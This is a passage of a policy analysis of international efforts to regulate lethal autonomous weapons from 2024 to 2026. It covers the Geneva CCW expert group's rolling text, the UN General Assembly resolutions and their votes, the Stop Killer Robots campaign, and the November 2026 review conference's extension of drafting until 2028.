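Russia's point about the main military powers has merit, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and rules that none of these powers accepted would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated. Article 36, which favours a new forum, agrees that the participation of states with military interests in the technology is important. But those states are also members of the General Assembly, so they could still take part if the talks moved to New York, though they could no longer block a decision.

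The claim that Geneva is open to everyone is weaker. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the New York meeting that countries outside the CCW were "most welcome" as observers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Observers can usually listen and speak, but they have no say in the consensus and some meetings are closed to them. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) reports that at the CCW's annual conference in November 2024, the chair discussed the rolling text at a meeting for CCW parties only. At the same conference, Russia blocked the rules of procedure, days after praising the forum's inclusiveness. The parties had to continue informally and without a livestream, though civil society could stay in the room.

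Russia also said that existing law did not need modernising and that it opposed any "artificial prohibitions" on these weapons. If Russia kept to that position, the GGE could reach consensus only by giving up on new rules. Acheson noticed that Russia took the opposite position on outer space in the same session, when it objected to states merely reaffirming existing law.

There is little sign that the New York consultations damaged the Geneva talks. The Assembly had repeatedly endorsed the GGE in the resolution, and the group continued to develop its rolling text.

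The campaign's answer to Russia was that states should discuss autonomous weapons systems in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The case for access is good. Article 36 points out that many Caribbean and Pacific states are interested in regulation but either have no diplomats in Geneva or have not joined the CCW. About 20% of the states at the May 2025 consultations were outside the convention, according to Munro and Hehir (2025) in *Our New York Readout*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter. That is about 19 countries, which is a real gain, but more than two-thirds of the 66 UN members outside the CCW did not attend.

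The claim "blockable by none" is harder to defend. No state could veto the resolution, and Russia lost the vote. But the campaign made this argument immediately after complaining that a few states had "successfully curtailed" the text, and those states had done this in the Assembly itself. The sponsors could have kept a stronger draft and outvoted its critics, but they presumably gave way because they wanted a large majority that included military powers. As long as sponsors want those votes, a minority can weaken a resolution without a veto.

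Campaigners also argued that the Geneva talks neglected ethics and human rights. They were partly right, because the GGE's rolling text of November 2024 did not explicitly deal with weapons that target people, the subject of the campaign's second ban. The text was still broad. Benjamin Perrin's briefing for the American Society of International Law, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, lists proposals in the text to limit the targets, duration and area of operations, to keep human control over a mission's parameters, and to reduce bias in AI. Article 36 judged that the text came close to the rules campaigners wanted on human control and "could easily" serve as a starting point for a treaty.

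Stop Killer Robots replied that the text carried little weight because states did not have to adopt it. This is the campaign's best argument against the Geneva talks, but the New York consultations could not solve the problem, because the Assembly had given them no power to negotiate either. Kmentt wanted the GGE to move on to treaty negotiations while other forums built momentum for regulation, and he did not present the consultations as a substitute for the Geneva talks.

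### The consultations of May 2025

Ninety-six states took part in the talks at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots called them the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons systems at the UN in New York. Guterres and Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, opened the talks with video messages that repeated their 2023 appeal.

The programme published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) had separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and another on regional conferences. Outside experts introduced some sessions, including Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on law and Brady Mabe of the ICRC on humanitarian issues. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, gave a briefing in the session on the Secretary-General's report, so the campaign took part as a briefer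 as well as from the floor.

The campaign reported that many governments supported prohibitions combined with regulations. Many, particularly from the Global South, feared that the weapons would spread quickly, including to armed groups, make it easier to start a war, and widen the advantage of stronger armies over weaker ones. Musa Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, warned that states that develop weapons without restraint eventually use them "without restraint".

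The ten campaign members who spoke included several groups much smaller than Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch, such as the campaign's Sri Lankan branch, the InterAgency Institute, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, PROTECTION, TEDIC and SEHLAC, a Latin American and Caribbean human security network. They raised concerns about digital dehumanisation, biased algorithms, human rights violations and the difficulty of holding anyone legally accountable for a machine's attack.

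The campaign's lunchtime side event, which UNODA lists as a joint event with Austria, also focused on human rights and took place on the first day. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic presented *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a report arguing that autonomous weapons systems threaten rights in peacetime as well as in war. Speakers from the campaign, Amnesty International and the ICRC joined them to discuss remote biometric surveillance and predictive tools, which governments already use and could build into weapons.

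Munro and Hehir called the meeting "a hard-fought victory" and said some of the states present had never engaged with the issue before. The campaign's count of supporters barely changed afterwards, which suggests that few states changed their position on a treaty.

Some participants thought supporters should go ahead without the military powers. At a side event run by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, one speaker argued that a treaty without Israel, the United States, China and Russia was "the middle ground". Another said such a treaty would help stigmatise the weapons whether or not those countries joined. This is a reasonable answer to Russia's argument about who takes part in the GGE, but it assumes that stigma would influence governments that have refused to be bound.

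After the meeting, Stop Killer Robots asked states to hold further talks in New York under the Assembly's authority. It also wanted a more ambitious resolution that autumn, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The Assembly adopted another resolution but did not renew the consultations.

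## The 2025 and 2026 resolutions and the Geneva review conference

In its third resolution on autonomous weapons systems, 80/57, the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish the text they were already drafting in Geneva, and it arranged no new talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots spent much of 2026 pressing those members to open treaty negotiations at their review conference that November, but they agreed to keep drafting instead.

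### The 2025 text

Yanitra Kumaraguru addressed the First Committee for Stop Killer Robots on 17 October 2025. She said states must "urgently begin negotiations" on a treaty and heed Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal for one by 2026. She also said militaries were using AI decision support systems in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and that some of these systems had contributed to immense harm. Those examples are a better argument for regulating military AI in general than for the campaign's treaty, which would not cover software that only recommends targets.

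Austria had already tabled its draft, L.41, and Kumaraguru told states committed to action that they "must support" it. After the May consultations, the campaign had asked for more talks in New York, but she did not repeat that request.

The draft offered much less than she had asked for. In the adopted text, the UN General Assembly calls on the CCW's members to "work towards completing" the GGE's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The text sets no date for negotiations and does not say whether the instrument should be binding. It "encourages" states to hold further exchanges without specifying where, when or for what purpose. The only other operative paragraphs stress the urgency of dealing with the weapons within the CCW and put the subject on the 2026 agenda.

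The preamble contains some of the campaign's themes in weaker form. The Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", but not meaningful human control, and does not mention weapons that target people. It again notes Guterres's calls for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and now adds his remark that the CCW's work is "moving in the right direction", which was useful to governments that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva.

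Austria introduced the draft with 21 other states and said that a legal framework with "clear red lines" was still a priority. The closest the text comes to a red line is its statement that countries must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which existing law already prohibits. Austria eventually had 30 co-sponsors, three more than in 2024 but 12 fewer than in 2023.

### Who voted for it

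The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs after the United States, Iran and Russia asked for votes. The totals below come from Reaching Critical Will. The last column shows how the United States voted in the committee, based on the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

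| Subject of the paragraph | Committee | Plenary | US vote in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the earlier resolutions | 144-1-9 | 146-1-9 | Yes |
| International law applies | 140-0-9 | 147-0-9 | Yes |
| Serious challenges and concerns | 144-0-8 | 150-0-8 | Yes |
| Arms race, conflict and proliferation | 143-0-8 | 149-0-8 | Yes |
| Related resolutions on military AI and human rights | 140-2-8 | 145-2-9 | Yes |
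| Contributions of civil society and others | 142-0-8 | 146-0-8 | Yes |
| Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-3-14 | 140-3-14 | No |
| Secretary-General's report and the 2025 consultations | 137-1-15 | 141-1-15 | No |
| Comprehensive approach and further exchanges | 142-0-10 | 147-0-10 | Yes |
| Completing the elements, with a view to negotiations | 135-5-13 | 138-5-14 | No |
| Agenda item for 2026 | 140-4-8 | 145-4-8 | No |
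| Whole resolution | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | No |

The United States had voted for both earlier resolutions. In 2025 it still supported seven of the 11 paragraphs, including those on international law, the risk of an arms race and further exchanges between states. It opposed the four that recorded Guterres's calls, welcomed the New York consultations, looked ahead to negotiations or kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It evidently objected to a path towards a treaty and to the Assembly's involvement, since it accepted most of the text on the dangers.

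The United States had resisted treaty negotiations in earlier years too, but now it voted no. It voted no on many subjects that autumn, early in Donald Trump's second presidency, so part of the change was probably a general turn against UN disarmament resolutions. According to the UN General Assembly's record, it cast the only votes against resolutions on the nuclear test ban treaty and the Disarmament Commission's report. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed two resolutions on military AI that the committee approved the same day.

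Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania had all abstained in the 2024 plenary but voted yes in the 2025 committee. India had gone from no to abstention to yes in three years. It had complained that talks outside the CCW duplicated effort, so dropping the New York consultations may well have won it over. Despite the American defection, the yes share of all votes, including abstentions, rose from 91% to 92% in the committee and from 90% to 93% in the plenary.

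### Reading the vote on paragraph 3

The Assembly came closest to endorsing negotiations in operative paragraph 3, on completing the elements. In the committee, the paragraph received 21 fewer yes votes than the resolution as a whole, which suggests that a sizeable group of states had doubts.

Most of the gap came from lower turnout, as 153 states voted on the paragraph and 169 on the whole text. The roll calls show that 23 states voted for the resolution but not for the paragraph. Fifteen of them cast no vote on the paragraph, including Vanuatu, a co-sponsor, which is very unlikely to have objected to it. The other eight abstained: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Nicaragua and Poland voted for the paragraph but abstained on the whole resolution.

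The 135 yes votes are close to the campaign's count of 130 treaty supporters, but they did not all come from the same states. The United Kingdom and Australia oppose negotiating a treaty but could still vote for the paragraph because the Assembly had left open what kind of instrument would follow. Argentina, which wanted a treaty when it signed the 2022 joint statement, voted against the paragraph. China and Türkiye, which the Future of Life Institute lists as treaty supporters, abstained on it, as they did on all the other paragraphs and on the text as a whole.

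The campaign judged the resolution much as it had in 2024. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "extremely disappointing" because the text did not reflect the majority's wish to launch negotiations. It described the resolution as "a modest approach" designed to support the GGE, and regretted the loss of the New York talks. Three weeks earlier it had welcomed the same draft. These positions are consistent, since a campaign can want a weak text to pass, but Stop Killer Robots' public support gave the sponsors little reason to strengthen it.

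"All eyes must now turn" to the GGE, the campaign wrote. Its mandate would end in 2026, just before the review conference.

### Support for the rolling text

In Geneva the campaign had something more specific to work with. At the GGE's session in September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. Automated Decision Research tracked how the group grew:

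| Date | States willing to negotiate on the text |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 |
| End of 2025 | 46 |
| August 2026 | Over 70 |
| 4 September 2026 | 76 |

The largest increase came at the GGE's session in March 2026, when 26 countries took this position for the first time. The researchers counted statements by individual governments and by groups, including one by the African Group of CCW members, so some countries may be on the list without having made a statement of their own.

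Seventy of the 76 states belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. This is a more useful measure than the total number of treaty supporters because it concerns a particular text and a next step. However, not all of the 76 are counted among those supporters, because, as Automated Decision Research acknowledges, some had not explicitly supported a legal instrument. They were willing to negotiate but might have settled for something non-binding.

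The team also recorded who spoke in the GGE. Of the 26 countries most active in the formal discussions in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had no declared position. Opponents were almost a third of this group, whereas the team's April 2025 count found only 12 among 195 states. Russia spoke most often. Because the GGE drafts by consensus, opponents can shape the wording line by line, however many other states prefer a stronger version.

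### The August 2026 plan

In its August 2026 briefing paper, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots set out how states could turn this support into negotiations. It said they should protect the text from cuts at the GGE's last session, then declare at the First Committee in October and November that they supported negotiations and intended to begin them urgently. They should then agree at the review conference on a mandate to negotiate a protocol to the CCW, with a one-year limit.

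The First Committee had a small part in this plan. The paper asked governments to speak there but made no request about the wording of that year's resolution. After three years of disappointing resolutions, the campaign was using the committee to build pressure before the Geneva review conference.

It also expected that Russia or another state might block a mandate, and proposed a way round the consensus rule under Article 8 of the convention. As the paper describes it, the procedure has three steps:

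1. One or more states send the UN Secretary-General, who acts as the convention's depositary, a written proposal for a new protocol.
2. He writes to all the parties to ask for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, meaning at least 65 of the 128, he convenes a negotiating conference. It is open to every state, including those outside the CCW.

This would combine the advantages of the two forums states had been arguing over. The negotiations would produce a protocol to the CCW, but no single state could stop them from starting, and countries outside the convention could take part.

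The 70 CCW members already willing to negotiate on the rolling text were enough to pass the threshold, but it is unclear whether they would have used it. Brazil repeated its joint statement at the final GGE session, now on behalf of 47 countries, and they promised to work "with all delegations towards a consensus outcome". A government can want negotiations without wanting to force them on Russia and the United States. The paper also does not explain how a conference convened under Article 8 would make decisions. Opponents could attend, and if it too worked by consensus, they could block the protocol.

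The campaign said that starting negotiations mattered more than the exact route or forum, and that willing states should go ahead if others refused. It was also willing to begin with a text that left out its second ban, on weapons that target people. The paper acknowledges that the GGE had not addressed these weapons, and asks states to deal with them during the negotiations. That would be difficult, because many states had agreed to negotiate from a text without such a ban and relatively few had asked for one.

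### The text agreed in September

The GGE finished its work at the start of September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country had overseen the talks, announced the agreement on 5 September.

Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the number of countries as 128, the CCW's full membership. Nobody blocked the text, but this does not mean that all 128 governments actively supported it. Automated Decision Research counted only 53 states that had spoken for themselves in the session's formal meetings by the morning of the last scheduled day.

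Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The 76 states had endorsed earlier versions of the text, dating from between May 2025 and the opening of the final session, so their support did not automatically extend to whatever the GGE agreed at the end of that session.

Russia and the United States had now accepted a common text without agreeing to make any of it binding. This was an advance on 2023, when the CCW's members had agreed only to formulate elements. States could also no longer justify delay by saying that they had nothing to negotiate from.

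### The 2026 resolution

The First Committee considered autonomous weapons systems again in October 2026, a few weeks before the review conference. Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported the resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

That was seven more than in the committee the year before, two more than in 2024 and one fewer than in 2023. Support in the committee had stayed between 156 and 164 for four years. Changes this small can easily come from attendance, as they did in 2024 and 2025, so the seven extra votes are not good evidence of growing agreement. It is also impossible to tell from the total whether governments used the session to declare that they were ready to negotiate, as the campaign had asked in August.

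### The review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

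The count of 130 includes states inside and outside the CCW and has accumulated since the campaign's monitoring began, whereas the count of 98 comes from a single conference of a treaty with 128 parties. The difference therefore does not show a fall in support. If nearly all of the 98 were parties, about three-quarters of the parties wanted binding rules.

At the review conference, the parties needed consensus and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. They extended the GGE's drafting work until 2028, an outcome Ziegler (2026) summed up in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), they left it to the GGE to recommend whether the finished document should have legal force. The GGE also decides by consensus, so any opponent of a treaty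 can block a recommendation for legal force too.

Press accounts differ on which countries were responsible for the weak outcome. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russia's opposition, and other reports say that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both Russia and the United States, while Reuters reports that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules within a short timeframe. Because one objection is enough to block a mandate and Russia objected, it is impossible to know whether the United States would have blocked one by itself.

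A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The talks could have ended with no mandate, which would have left the GGE's text without an official forum. In August, the campaign had written that further discussion in search of consensus was "not enough" and that only a move to treaty negotiations would be acceptable in 2026. The conference did not meet that demand, since it gave states two more years to draft instead of the one year of negotiations the campaign had wanted.

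A state can still propose a protocol under Article 8 without the conference's permission. By the campaign's count, 98 states support a binding instrument. These probably include the 65 parties needed, but they would have to be willing to proceed over the objections of Russia and the United States.
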